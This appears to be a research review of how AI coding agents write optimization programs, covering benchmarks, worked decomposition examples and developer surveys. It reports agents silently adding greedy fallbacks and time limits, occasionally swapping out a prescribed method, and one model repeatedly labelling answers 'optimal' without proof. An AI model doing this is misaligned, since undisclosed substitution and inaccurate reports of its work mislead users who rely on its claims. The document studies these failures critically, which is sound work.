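In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer model, rewrite the formulations of eight problems to make them faster to solve. They kept a new version only if its answers passed a check against the original formulation and it was also faster on separate instances. The average speed-up was between 1.55 and 2.26 times, depending on how they chose which earlier attempts to show the AI model. None of the formulations they selected returned an invalid answer in the final test.

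All eight problems asked only for a feasible solution, which makes some shortcuts safer. The largest speed-up, about 250 times, came from a formulation that considered only solutions with a particular beginning. This restriction does no harm if at least one of those solutions is feasible. In an optimization problem, however, the best solution might begin differently, and checking the constraints would not reveal that it had been excluded.

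For optimization, *LeanPlan* (2026) requires a proof instead. Its AI agents write heuristics for planning problems, where the task is to reach a goal in the fewest steps. Each heuristic estimates how many steps remain, and the agents must also write a computer-checked proof that it never overestimates. The planner can then use the estimate to speed up the search by skipping parts of it, while still guaranteeing an optimal plan. The agents produced heuristics and proofs for all 13 kinds of planning problem, and with them LeanPlan solved more tasks overall than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The proofs, and so the guarantee, apply only to tasks that meet certain assumptions.

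### Why the researchers banned fallbacks and time limits

The most direct evidence of silent substitution in Wang and colleagues' paper comes from two rules in their prompts. For OR-Tools programs, the prompt prohibited any fallback to plain Python and required a clear error if OR-Tools was missing. They explain that without this rule, the AI models wrapped the call to CP-SAT in code that passed hard instances to a hand-written Python loop.

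The other rule barred the AI models from setting their own time limits, which they had often done. The programs returned only the solution, in a fixed format with no status field, so a user would not have known whether CP-SAT had finished.

In plain Python, the detailed instructions banned time limits but did not mention limits on the number of steps. The perfect square program used a step limit, which also ends the search early.

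Wang and colleagues do not report how many programs had fallbacks or time limits before they added the rules. They also told the AI models to output only code, so a model that switched methods could have mentioned it in a code comment but not in a message to the user. The observation therefore shows that AI models will add a fallback to a program that is supposed to use an exact solver, but it can't show how often they would do so without telling the user.

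## An audit of solver code when the method is prescribed

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI models could choose any search method when they wrote plain Python. Cheng and colleagues prescribed the method in the DecompGym benchmark, from October 2026, so their results show how often an agent replaces an explicitly requested method. They also show how often a program reports an answer as optimal without proving it.

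DecompGym has 81 instances of nine problem types, such as choosing warehouse sites, packing bins and scheduling shifts. The prescribed method is Benders decomposition for 45 of them and column generation for the other 36. Both methods split a large problem into smaller ones that exchange information. Twelve AI models (five GPT, six Claude and one Gemini) each ran in their developer's own coding tool. For each instance, the agent received the data, a problem description and a set of rules. It then wrote a Python program that could call Gurobi, but it could not run the program before submitting it.

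Each program had to pass three checks, in this order:

1. The program runs without errors and finishes within 60 seconds.
2. The answer satisfies every constraint, and a separate copy of GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, finds that the code really uses the prescribed method.
3. The objective value is within 1% of the optimum, which Cheng and colleagues had computed in advance.

The judge audited the code by reading it, without running the program. Its instructions were to trace the code from its starting point to the lines that write the answer, and to give no credit for function names, comments or functions that the program never calls.

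Gurobi could have solved every instance directly, so the rules barred programs from handing it the full problem, even as a backup. An ordinary user would probably welcome that shortcut because it is exact, but here it would have defeated the purpose of the test. A program could report "optimal" only if it had proved that no better solution exists. Otherwise it had to report "feasible", which carried no scoring penalty. Cheng and colleagues' own programs, which used the prescribed methods under the same time limit, passed on all 81 instances, and the slowest took 27 seconds.

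### How the two methods work

Benders decomposition suits problems in which a few large decisions determine the cost of many small ones. Suppose a company can open warehouse X for 4, warehouse Y for 3, or both, and must supply two customers. Delivering to the first customer costs 1 from X and 7 from Y. Delivering to the second costs 6 from X and 2 from Y.

The method alternates between a master problem, which chooses the warehouses, and a subproblem, which finds the cheapest deliveries from them. At first the master problem doesn't include delivery costs, so its solution is to open Y alone, for 3. The subproblem gives a delivery cost of 9 from Y, which brings the total to 12. It also gives a cut, which is a lower limit on the delivery cost of every other plan. Opening X as well would save 6 on the first customer and nothing on the second, so deliveries cost at least 3 if X is open and at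 least 9 if it is not. The limit of 3 also holds for a plan with X alone, because closing Y can't make deliveries cheaper.

With this cut, opening X alone appears cheapest, at 4 + 3 = 7, but its deliveries actually cost 7, so the total is 11. The second cut sets a lower bound on delivery costs of 7 without Y and 3 with it. The master problem's new solution opens both warehouses, for an estimated 7 + 3 = 10, and solving the subproblem confirms that the deliveries cost 3.

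| Round | Warehouses opened | Estimated total (lower bound) | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | X | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | X and Y | 10 | 10 |

The master problem never overestimates delivery costs, so its lowest total is a lower bound on the cost of every plan. In the third round, this bound equals the cost of an actual plan, which proves that plan optimal.

Column generation suits problems with too many options to list, such as the cutting patterns in the roll-cutting task from the section on reported cases. Suppose the rolls are 10 wide and customers order three pieces of width 6 and six of width 4. The master problem is to choose how many rolls to cut with each pattern. It starts with two patterns, one with a single piece of width 6 and one with two pieces of width 4. Filling the orders with these patterns takes 3 + 3 = 6 rolls.

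The method then solves a pricing problem to find a pattern worth adding. In the current patterns, a piece of width 6 takes a whole roll and a piece of width 4 takes half of one, so their prices are 1 and 0.5. A pattern with one piece of each width fits on a roll and is worth 1.5, more than the one roll it uses, so the method adds it. As Desrosiers and Lübbecke (2005) explain in *A Primer in Column Generation*, this search for the most valuable pattern is a knapsack problem.

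At this stage the master problem is a relaxation that allows fractions of rolls. Its solution now uses three mixed rolls and 1.5 rolls of the pattern with two pieces of width 4, for a total of 4.5 rolls. The dual value of each piece becomes 0.5. No roll can hold more than two pieces, so no pattern has a total value above 1 and the method stops adding patterns.

At the final prices, the nine pieces are worth 4.5 in total and no roll can hold pieces worth more than 1. Every plan therefore needs at least 4.5 rolls, and since rolls come whole, at least five. An integer program over the three patterns then finds a plan that uses exactly five, with three mixed rolls and two for the remaining pieces of width 4.

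### Why an optimal answer failed the audit

One DecompGym instance has rolls 247 cm wide and an order that includes 41 pieces of 137 cm. Claude Sonnet 5's first program for it used column generation and returned a plan with 87 rolls, which is the true optimum. The judge agreed that the method was genuine but rejected the program for the way it set its status:

```python
if final.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL:
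    status = "optimal"
```

Here `final` is the integer program over the patterns the code generated. Gurobi's OPTIMAL status applies only to plans built from those patterns, so a plan that uses another pattern might need only 86 rolls.

The proof requires a second number. Let N be the fewest rolls that any plan needs, P the fewest with the generated patterns, and R the value of the relaxation once pricing has finished. Then

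R ≤ N ≤ P.

The first inequality holds because the relaxation covers every possible pattern and allows fractions of rolls. The second holds because limiting the choice of patterns can't reduce the number of rolls. Since N is a whole number, it is at least R rounded up. If P equals R rounded up, N must have the same value and the plan is optimal. Gurobi's status for the integer program establishes P but not R.

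Claude Sonnet 5's program solved both the relaxation and the integer program but never compared them. A correct version of the rule would look something like this:

```python
if pricing_finished and rolls == math.ceil(relaxation - 1e-6):
    status = "optimal"
else:
    status = "feasible"
```

The function `math.ceil` rounds up, and subtracting a millionth first keeps a tiny numerical error from turning 87 into 88. The condition `pricing_finished` is just as important, because without it the relaxation and the integer program can agree on a number that is too high. In the example with rolls 10 wide, a program that ran out of time before adding the mixed pattern would get 6 from both, although five rolls are enough.

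Pricing can finish without generating the best option. Desrosiers and Lübbecke show this with a search for the cheapest route through a small network within 14 units of time. Pricing stops after generating four routes, and only two of them meet the time limit, at costs of 15 and 24. An integer program over the four would therefore return 15 with the status OPTIMAL, even though the best route costs 13.

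The relaxation can mix routes, and its best mix is 20% of one route and 80% of another that has a low cost but is too slow. The mix has a cost of 7 and takes exactly 14 units of time on average. At that point, the method adds 2 to a route's cost for each unit of time it takes, and a new route can improve the mix only if this combined cost is below 35.

| Route | Cost | Time | Cost plus 2 per unit of time |
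|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the mix | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| 80% of the mix | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Best route within the limit | 13 | 13 | 39 |

The best route would not improve the mix, so pricing does not add it. Comparing the relaxation's value of 7 with the integer program's value of 15 would have revealed a problem here. To find the best route, the method has to keep generating routes while it splits the problem by branch and bound, a combination called branch-and-price.

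The loss can be far greater on a real problem. In *Branch-and-Price*, Barnhart, Johnson and colleagues (1994) describe an airline crew problem with 400 flights, where each option is a sequence of flights for one crew. They generated 9,400 sequences to solve the relaxation. After two days of computing, the only whole-number solution they could find with those sequences cost 13,000. When they continued generating sequences during branch and bound, they found a solution that cost 800. This was below the relaxation's value of 1,600, which was not a valid lower bound because their approximate pricing had not solved the relaxation to optimality.

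DecompGym's instances are much smaller, with at most 29 items for bin packing and at most nine jobs and three machines for assignment. A program that uses the same shortcut may find the optimum on these instances but produce a solution far from optimal for an airline's schedule.

*Polynomial and Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Two Classes of Bin Packing Instances* (da Silva, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the optimum equals the rounded-up relaxation for most standard cutting-stock and bin-packing instances. But one well-known collection has 250 instances that researchers built so that the optimum is always one more than the rounded-up relaxation. On these, a program can find an optimal plan that still doesn't match the relaxation, and it then needs a stronger method, such as branch-and-price, to prove the plan is optimal.

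Benders decomposition can leave a similar gap. On one small instance of choosing depots and delivery routes, Cheng and colleagues' own program stopped with a bound of 15.541 and a plan that cost 15.745. Solving the whole problem with Gurobi confirmed that 15.745 was optimal, but the decomposition had not proved it, so the program correctly reported "feasible". Their programs reported "feasible" on 27 of the 81 instances, and 24 of those answers were optimal, so the label doesn't mean that an answer is poor.

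### What the audit rejected

Of the 972 first attempts, 853 (88%) passed all three checks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed every instance on the first attempt, and seven of the 12 models passed more than 90%.

After a failure, the agent had up to nine more attempts, in two separate series. In one series, it started from scratch each time. In the other, the same AI model first diagnosed what had gone wrong, and the agent then revised its program. Together with the first attempts, this produced 1,429 programs, of which the audit rejected 108. Cheng and colleagues read the judge's explanation for each rejection and sorted them by the main fault:

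| Fault | First attempts | Retries from scratch | Retries after diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported "optimal" without proof | 29 | 63 | 4 | 96 |
| The decomposition never ran or had no effect | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| A heuristic or enumeration produced the answer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All faults | 39 | 64 | 5 | 108 |

The four programs in the third row come closest to replacing an exact solver with a greedy routine. One type of fallback packed bins using the greedy first-fit decreasing rule. Another listed every allowed shift, which breaks the benchmark's rules but omits no options, so some of the four programs may have been exact. Agents replaced the prescribed method outright in only about 0.3% of attempts.

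The rate could be higher in ordinary use, where a user might write only "use integer programming". The agents had several paragraphs of rules that described the method and banned particular shortcuts. The audit was also lenient in allowing a program to start from a heuristic solution and return it if the decomposition found nothing better, as long as the program reported its status honestly.

The eight inactive decompositions look more like programming errors than attempts to save work. Six of them contained the faulty stopping test described earlier, which compares infinity with itself. In the warehouse example, such a program would choose warehouse Y in the first round and stop before calculating any delivery costs. In another program, the master problem's objective omitted the estimated cost of later decisions, so the cuts could not affect its choices.

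**Unproved claims of optimality.** Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 unproved claims. Many were repeats, because it often repeated the mistake when it started from scratch, so first attempts are a fairer measure. On first attempts, it claimed optimality without proof in 26 of its 36 column-generation programs, while the other eleven models did so in three of 396. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the next version, never did.

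Every agent received instructions stating that an optimal solution to the integer program over the generated options does not prove global optimality, so a lack of instructions did not cause the mistake. The scoring did not encourage the mistake either, since 115 of the 1,080 programs that passed all three checks reported "feasible".

These programs used the prescribed method, so they don't meet the definition of silent substitution, but the effect on a user is similar. Column generation followed by a single integer program is a heuristic, which Cheng and colleagues call by its usual name, price-and-branch. A user who reads "optimal" in its output will believe the plan is guaranteed to be the best and may stop looking for a better one. Agents in this test rarely abandoned the requested method, but one widely used model regularly reported a proof of optimality that its code had not produced.

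Of the 108 rejected programs, 93 returned feasible answers within 1% of the optimum. Cheng and colleagues use the term "method-conformance gap" for programs that pass every check of their output but fail the audit of their code. Even a user who knew the true optimum and tested against it would have accepted all 93.

Many of the unproved claims of optimality were probably true. Of the 29 first attempts that reported "optimal" without proof, 22 had feasible answers within 1% of the optimum. When the optimum is below 100 rolls, an answer within 1% must be optimal, because one extra roll adds more than 1%. The 88-roll plan for the instance above would have failed the 1% test. If Cheng and colleagues had accepted unproved claims that came with good answers, Claude Sonnet 5's first-attempt score would have risen from 46 to 66 of the 81 instances, and no other model's score would have changed by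 more than one.

The audit can't catch every shortfall either. Twenty-three first attempts passed it and returned feasible answers that were more than 1% from the optimum. Eighteen of these were Benders programs that used the prescribed method but stopped at a plan that was not good enough.

All of these counts depend on a single AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models tested and received a perfect score. It judged programs in separate sessions, but AI judges can favor the output of their own model. Cheng and colleagues did not check every verdict against the code and did not review any accepted program by hand, so nobody knows how many departures from the method the judge missed. If it overlooked some heuristics, outright replacement was more common than the four cases suggest. Claude Sonnet 5's mistake is easier to verify, at least in the 87-roll program, because it lies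 in one test of Gurobi's status.

### Which failures the agents repaired

In the series with diagnosis, the AI model received the failed code, its output and the judge's explanation, and wrote advice for the next attempt, which the agent received along with the old program. Of these retries, 66% (117 of 176) passed all three checks, compared with 39% (110 of 281) of the retries from scratch.

These percentages exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because each time an agent started from scratch and failed again, it added another failed attempt. The first retry is a fairer comparison because both series started from the same 119 failures. Diagnosis fixed 94 of them and starting again fixed 67. By the tenth attempt the difference was small: one series had solved 970 of the 972 cases and the other 963. Cheng and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the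 old program.

Diagnosis worked best right after an audit rejection, when 41 of 44 retries passed every check, compared with 38 of 101 attempts from scratch. On the 87-roll instance, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same unproved claim in all ten independent attempts. Given the judge's explanation, it corrected the program on the second attempt. The new version returned the same 87 rolls and the same status, but it proved the status by checking that pricing had finished and comparing the integer program with the rounded-up relaxation.

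The success rate is high partly because the repair is easy. The judge had identified the exact lines at fault, and a program can satisfy the rule by always reporting "feasible". Claude Sonnet 5's advice on the 87-roll program described this as the simplest fix. This change makes the report honest but doesn't give the user a proof or a better plan. Excluding cases in which a good answer came with an unproved claim, the advantage of diagnosis at the second attempt falls from 27 cases to eight.

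Agents had much more trouble when the answer was feasible but too far from the optimum. Even with diagnosis, they fixed only 25 of 64 such failures at the next attempt. In these cases the feedback showed only that the objective value had missed its target, not what the optimum was, how large the shortfall was or which part of the program to change. Both cases that remained unsolved after ten attempts with diagnosis ended with a feasible answer that was too far from the optimum.

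Most of the remaining shortfalls came from one type of problem, in which a company ships goods from suppliers to customers and pays a fixed charge for each route it opens. The master problem picks the routes and at first tends to pick too few to carry all the goods. The subproblem then returns a cut that rules out this choice, and the process repeats. On one large instance, Cheng and colleagues' own program needed 207 rounds. A poor answer could come from an incorrect cut, a stopping test that ends the search too early, or a program too slow to finish, and the feedback was the same for all three.

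Cheng and colleagues suggest giving the agent the bounds or the gap the solver reports when it stops. In a minimization problem, a lower bound that is still rising when time runs out would point to slow progress. A lower bound above the cost of a known feasible plan would prove that at least one cut is wrong.

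## Benchmarks that let the agent choose the method

Unlike DecompGym, most optimization benchmarks let the agent choose the method. Greedy routines are allowed, so these benchmarks measure which methods agents tend to choose and how good their answers are, not how often they ignore a request for an exact method. But an agent that prefers heuristics when free to choose may also be more likely to write one when the user has asked for something else. In the results so far, agents call an exact solver for most problems but less often than human experts do, and several newer models use more heuristics than older ones.

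### Which methods agents choose

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison with experts. For *OR-License*, they built 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries and ran eleven AI models on them. They used the same seven labels for the techniques in the submitted programs and in the experts' original solutions, which the clients had accepted. The table shows three of the labels.

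| Technique | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose solver | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Greedy or rule-based construction | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| Listing candidates and comparing them | 12.3% | 3.2% |

The difference in greedy methods amounts to about three tasks per model. Solver use also varied between models, from 67.7% to 87.1% of tasks.

None of these labels proves that a solution is inexact, since an exact program can work without a solver or include a greedy step. The experts also took shortcuts, guiding the search with a simpler score of their own instead of the client's full objective in 38.7% of tasks, compared with 26.4% for the AI models.

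*FrontierOR* (Kong, Jiang et al., 2026) shows how the choice of method differs between older and newer models. It uses 180 problems from papers in operations research, the field that applies optimization to practical decisions. For each problem, each AI model received a plain-language description and wrote one Python program, which could call the Gurobi solver and run for up to an hour. AI agents then labeled each program's main method as a direct solver call, decomposition, a greedy heuristic, local search, a hybrid of heuristic and solver, or something else. A human expert had helped refine the labeling criteria on 50 cases.

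Programs from the older models mostly gave Gurobi the whole problem, including 151 of the 152 labeled programs from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Local searches and hybrids were more common in programs from several 2026 models, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Kong and colleagues interpret this as stronger models fitting the method to the problem. They may be right, but giving Gurobi the whole problem is safer for a user who wants a proof, because the program then at least has a bound to report.

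*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) also labeled the methods agents attempted on 107 tasks, such as scheduling surgeries and planning bicycle lanes. Several agents mainly wrote an optimization model and passed it to a solver, while others more often split the problem into parts or repaired a rough first solution. In a separate run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had access to nine guides by human experts, including one on local search and related heuristics for cases where an exact solver is too slow. It opened that guide on only one of the 107 tasks. This is weak evidence that it seldom looked for a heuristic, since it could have written one without the guide.

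### How good the answers are

In ORAgentBench, each agent had 45 minutes per task to read the files and write a program, which then had five minutes to run. The instructions suggested using SCIP directly where practical and allowed heuristics "when exact optimization is too slow". They also required a log that included the solver's status, where the agent could disclose that it had used a heuristic.

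Li and colleagues tested fourteen combinations of AI model and coding tool. The best, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 38 tasks (35.51%). Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code passed 37, and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex passed 35. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4 returned feasible answers on 61 tasks. Of these, 23 failed because their objective values were not good enough, which a user who checked only the constraints would have missed.

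Failing this test does not always mean a large loss, however. The score compares the answer with a reference solution and, where one is available, with a bound. For a minimization problem, let O be the cost of the agent's answer, R the cost of the reference solution and B the lower bound. The quality score is

q = ½ × (1 + (R − O)/(R − B)),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 cut to 1. Matching the reference gives 0.5, reaching the bound gives 1, and a passing answer needs more than 0.4.

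If the reference costs 100 and the agent's answer costs 101, the answer scores 0.25 and fails when the bound is 98, but scores 0.45 and passes when the bound is 90. A tighter bound therefore makes the test stricter, and an answer can fail even if it costs less than 1% more than the reference. When the reference and the bound are practically equal, a different formula gives an answer that matches the reference the full score of 1, and an answer passes if its shortfall is less than 1.4 times the task's tolerance.

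Li and colleagues attribute 54.8% of the failed attempts to errors in the optimization model, such as a missing rule. Their "weak solver" category covers every feasible answer that missed the quality threshold, whatever method produced it, so it would include answers from an integer program that ran out of time as well as those from a greedy routine. They also found the same methods in passing and failing runs, so their analysis doesn't show that heuristics caused the poor answers.

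In one of their cases, a heuristic could easily be blamed for a shortfall caused mainly by a wrong formula. The task was to choose from 45 street projects so that cyclists could reach jobs and services quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus combined integer programming with greedy swaps and returned a feasible plan worth about 5% less than the reference. Its formula for the value of a trip gave a 30-minute trip a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.35. The swaps improved the plan according to that formula, and an exact solver would have optimized the same formula. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 also finished with a round of swaps, but it scored each plan correctly and matched the reference.

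**Comparison with Gurobi.** FrontierOR has five large instances of each problem, 900 in all. Kong and colleagues compared each feasible answer with the best one Gurobi found in an hour. The table shows percentages of all 900 instances for eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Released | Feasible | Feasible and at most 1% worse than Gurobi | Feasible but more than 1% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
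| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 69% | 60% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 47% | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 46% | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 44% | 32% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 39% | 35% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 34% | 29% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 9% | 8% | 1% |

The answers in the last column have the shortfalls that would be hardest to notice. They make up about a quarter of the feasible answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.8-Max, but only about a tenth of those from Kimi K3. All three models are among those that used heuristics more often, so a preference for heuristics does not by itself explain the difference. The table may understate the shortfall, because Gurobi had not proved its own answer optimal on about half of the instances.

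Two programs for the orienteering problem give clearer evidence. In this problem, a traveler has a limited distance and must choose which places to visit, and in what order, to collect the greatest total prize value. Claude Opus 4.6's program used greedy construction and local search on the five large instances, each with 500 places. Its tours were all feasible, but their prizes were worth 6.83% to 20.43% less than those in Gurobi's reference solutions. Claude Fable 5's program built a first tour with a heuristic, gave it to Gurobi as a starting point and added constraints during the search as they were needed. Its prize totals were within 0.01% of the reference on every instance. Both programs ran for about an hour per instance, so the greedy program did not save time.

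In OR-License the feasible answers were much closer to the reference. The models' average scores on their feasible answers ranged from 96.92% of the expert's result for Tencent's Hy3 to 101.01% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, where 100% means equal quality. The models differed far more in how often they returned a feasible answer, from 45.16% for Hy3 to 88.39% for xAI's Grok 4.6. The quality scores suggest that agents can choose their own methods on commercial problems without losing much relative to experts. They do not show how close the answers were to optimal, because some of the experts' solutions also relied on heuristics.

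These scores are for particular models, and newer models have come out since. Scores also vary with the coding tool. GPT-5.6 Sol returned feasible answers in 84.52% of its OR-License runs with Claude Code and 92.90% with Codex.

### Whether the code matches the stated model

An agent could describe an integer program in its write-up and then deliver a greedy loop. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of mismatch. Each AI model read a business problem and produced a mathematical model, code and a report. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results against checklists, with help from automatic tests. One score, out of 5, measured how well the code implemented the mathematical model in the write-up. A program would lose points if it dropped a constraint or used a different method from the one named in the write-up.

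The five language models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3-Max and Qwen 3.5-Plus. All five scored higher for consistency between the mathematical model and the code than for correctness of the mathematical model, where even Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest overall, averaged only about 1.65. They often misunderstood the problem and then wrote code that matched their misunderstanding. This counts against the idea that AI-written code commonly departs from the method described in its write-up. It is less informative about departures from a user's request, since an agent that chooses a greedy method, describes it and implements it would be consistent.

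The checklists also exaggerate the difference between the two scores. One task was to divide a company's engineers between two product lines. With 12 engineers there are only 4,096 possible divisions, and a program that tried them all would find the best value, 189. Fu and colleagues would still give it at most 2 out of 5 for the correctness of its model, because they expected a semidefinite relaxation, a continuous version of the problem that gives a bound, followed by rounding to a valid division. Rounding alone does not guarantee an optimal answer, so an exact program would score lower than one that may only be approximate. The checklist is partly justified, because the task required code that also worked for larger companies, where trying every division would take too long.

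Code that matches the stated model can still come with an unreliable report. Kimi-K2.5 scored close to zero on whether running its code reproduced the results in its report. A user can't rely on such a report's claim that an answer is optimal.

### When an exact solver may not finish

The best argument for heuristics is that an exact solver may take too long on a large problem. In FrontierOR, Gurobi failed to prove optimality within an hour on 471 of the 900 large instances, and the median gap it reported on these was 24.3%. On those instances, a user who insisted on an exact method would have had a feasible solution after an hour, but no proof that it was close to optimal.

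AI-written programs sometimes did better than Gurobi on such problems. Kong and colleagues selected 50 of the hardest tasks and compared objective values wherever a program returned a feasible answer. For eight of the twelve models, these answers were better than Gurobi's on average, by about 11% for Claude Fable 5 and 17% for Kimi K3, relative to the larger of the two objective values. These averages leave out the many instances on which the programs found no feasible answer.

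Testing and revision improved the programs further. The best of three automated systems started from the strongest model's first attempts and tried 20 candidate programs per task, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revisions. The share of unseen instances with an answer at most 1% worse than Gurobi's rose from 54% to 80%. Another system revised a scheduling program whose answers were 8.4% to 13.5% worse than Gurobi's into one that beat Gurobi on all four test instances. The new program combined simple dispatching rules, local search and integer programming.

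A method without a guarantee can also find the optimum much faster. On one bin-packing instance, Gurobi took 162 seconds to reach 53 bins, while GPT-5.6 Sol's program took under seven seconds using price-and-branch, the heuristic from the DecompGym audit.

Established methods still tend to outperform agents overall. CO-Bench, with 36 problems, and HeuriGym, with nine, are earlier benchmarks of AI-written optimization algorithms. Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) write in *The FrontierOR Challenge* that in both, as in FrontierOR, agents trail expert algorithms and commercial solvers and are weakest at performing consistently across problems. Kong and colleagues also programmed the specialized algorithms from their 180 source papers. These came within 1% of Gurobi's answer, or beat it, on 79% of the large instances, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5. Only 13% of the papers proposed heuristics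 or hybrids of heuristics and solvers. Most handled large problems through exact methods or decomposition that exploited the problem's structure.

The FrontierOR Challenge, a competition that Wang, Hajek and colleagues announced in November 2026, will provide newer results. Its first round opens on January 4, 2027. Programs will have between ten seconds and five minutes per instance, and the score will depend only on the objective value, with running time as a tiebreaker. A proof of optimality will not raise the score, so heuristics may do well, but the results will not show what the same agents do when a user asks for a proof.

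An agent can give up on an exact method too soon. In the bicycle-lane task, one run of GPT-5.4 solved the problem to optimality in 257 seconds, within the five-minute limit. Another run, which followed one of the expert guides, gave SCIP only about 60 seconds before switching to a heuristic, and its plan was worth 18.6% less. The rules allowed the switch, so this was not a silent substitution. But if a user had asked for integer programming, the size of the problem would not have excused an undisclosed switch, since the exact method needed only about three more minutes.

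Problem size is generally a poor guide to whether an exact solver will finish, so an agent has to run the solver to find out. Kong and colleagues chose their problems because these called for more than a standard solver, yet Gurobi proved optimality on 429 of the 900 large instances within an hour. A slow first run may also call for a better formulation instead of a heuristic. On another ORAgentBench task, GPT-5.4's first program covered 912 options and stopped with a gap of 13.2%. A second run removed options that others made unnecessary and solved an integer program over 184 patterns to optimality in 8.4 seconds, which raised the quality score from 0.074 to 0.746. The proof of optimality held for the whole problem only if removing the other options was valid.

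A heuristic may be the better choice when a problem really is too large for an exact solver, but the agent should still tell the user about the change. An agent that has tried the solver can explain why it switched, for example: "After an hour the gap was still 24%, so this program uses local search and can't prove that its answer is optimal."

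## Whether users check for optimality

A silent substitution does much less harm if the user catches it. In surveys, most developers say they check AI-written code in some way, but the checks they describe would usually miss a feasible answer that is worse than the optimum.

No survey or interview study appears to have asked people who use AI for optimization whether they check that the answers are optimal, or asked practitioners in general whether they look at the optimality gap. Gurobi's surveys of its own users come closest. Gurobi (2025) found that 6% of the commercial users it surveyed combined optimization with generative AI. Gurobi (2026) surveyed more than 1,180 faculty and students about how they teach and apply optimization. Everyone in these surveys already uses a solver, so even a question about gaps would miss the people most at risk, who unknowingly receive a greedy routine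 and have no gap to look at.

Papers on AI and optimization discuss what users would need to check, but don't show what users do in practice. *VeriSimpl* (2026) argues that AI-written solver code leaves the burden of verification entirely on the user. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2025) warns that when a generative model produces a solution directly, it is unclear how close to optimal the solution is.

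### What developers say about checking

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025, all of whom had recently used AI at work. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) headlines the finding that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it, which means adding it to a project's permanent record. That figure counts only developers who completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Another 27% somewhat agreed, and only 14% disagreed. Those who somewhat agreed probably check most of the time. ITPro reported that fewer than half review the code before committing it, which drops the word "always" and makes developers sound more careless than they said they were.

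Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that people check too little. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* acknowledges that Sonar recruited some of the respondents from its own user community. The statement also doesn't define what counts as a check, so a developer who reads every line and one who runs the program once could both completely agree with it.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about trust instead in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 14,304 people who chose among statements about AI output at work, 48.0% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", the most popular option. This figure happens to match Sonar's but measures something else, since people can hold this view and still not check.

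The rule is sensible for most code but can mislead users of optimization programs. A hospital manager can easily verify that a roster covers every shift, and may then trust that it is also optimal, which nobody has verified.

Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that 46% of developers in the 2025 survey distrusted AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow counts 87% of the 2026 respondents as having some trust, but this includes the 16.3% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, so it is hard to tell whether attitudes have changed. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the 2025 respondents came mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels, which favors its most active users. Stack Overflow also sells companies "verified" technical knowledge for use with AI, so it benefits if developers worry about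 unverified answers.

In a much smaller survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one respondent had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and the careful readers reported this less often. This figure includes only bugs that someone eventually noticed, so it leaves out any shortfall that went undetected.

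### Which checks could reveal a suboptimal answer

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about how people check AI output. In a 2025 survey, researchers, most of them at US universities, each described one recent programming task for which they had used AI. One question was "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" O'Brien and colleagues sorted the answers from 506 accounts into categories, and an account could fall into several. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, indicates whether each check could expose a greedy routine.

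| Check | Share of accounts | Could it reveal a feasible but suboptimal answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% | Not by itself |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% | Rarely, since every constraint holds |
| Read the code | 19.4% | Yes, if the reader recognizes the method |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% | Sometimes, for example with a route on a map |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% | Sometimes, if the loss is large |
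| Compared with a known result | 7.5% | Yes, if the known result is better |
| Ran a set of tests | 2.8% | Only if a test includes a true optimum |
| Checked the math by hand | 1.2% | Yes, on small cases |

The 59 accounts of mathematical and scientific computing, a category that includes numerical optimization, described more thorough checking than most. In 34 of them, the researcher described more than one kind of check, and in only seven did the researcher rely on running the code alone. But one researcher added a function whose "heavy math" they only partly understood, saw no need to understand the rest, and judged it only by whether it returned the expected results. That check works if the researcher knows what result to expect, but someone running an optimization program usually doesn't know the best value in advance.

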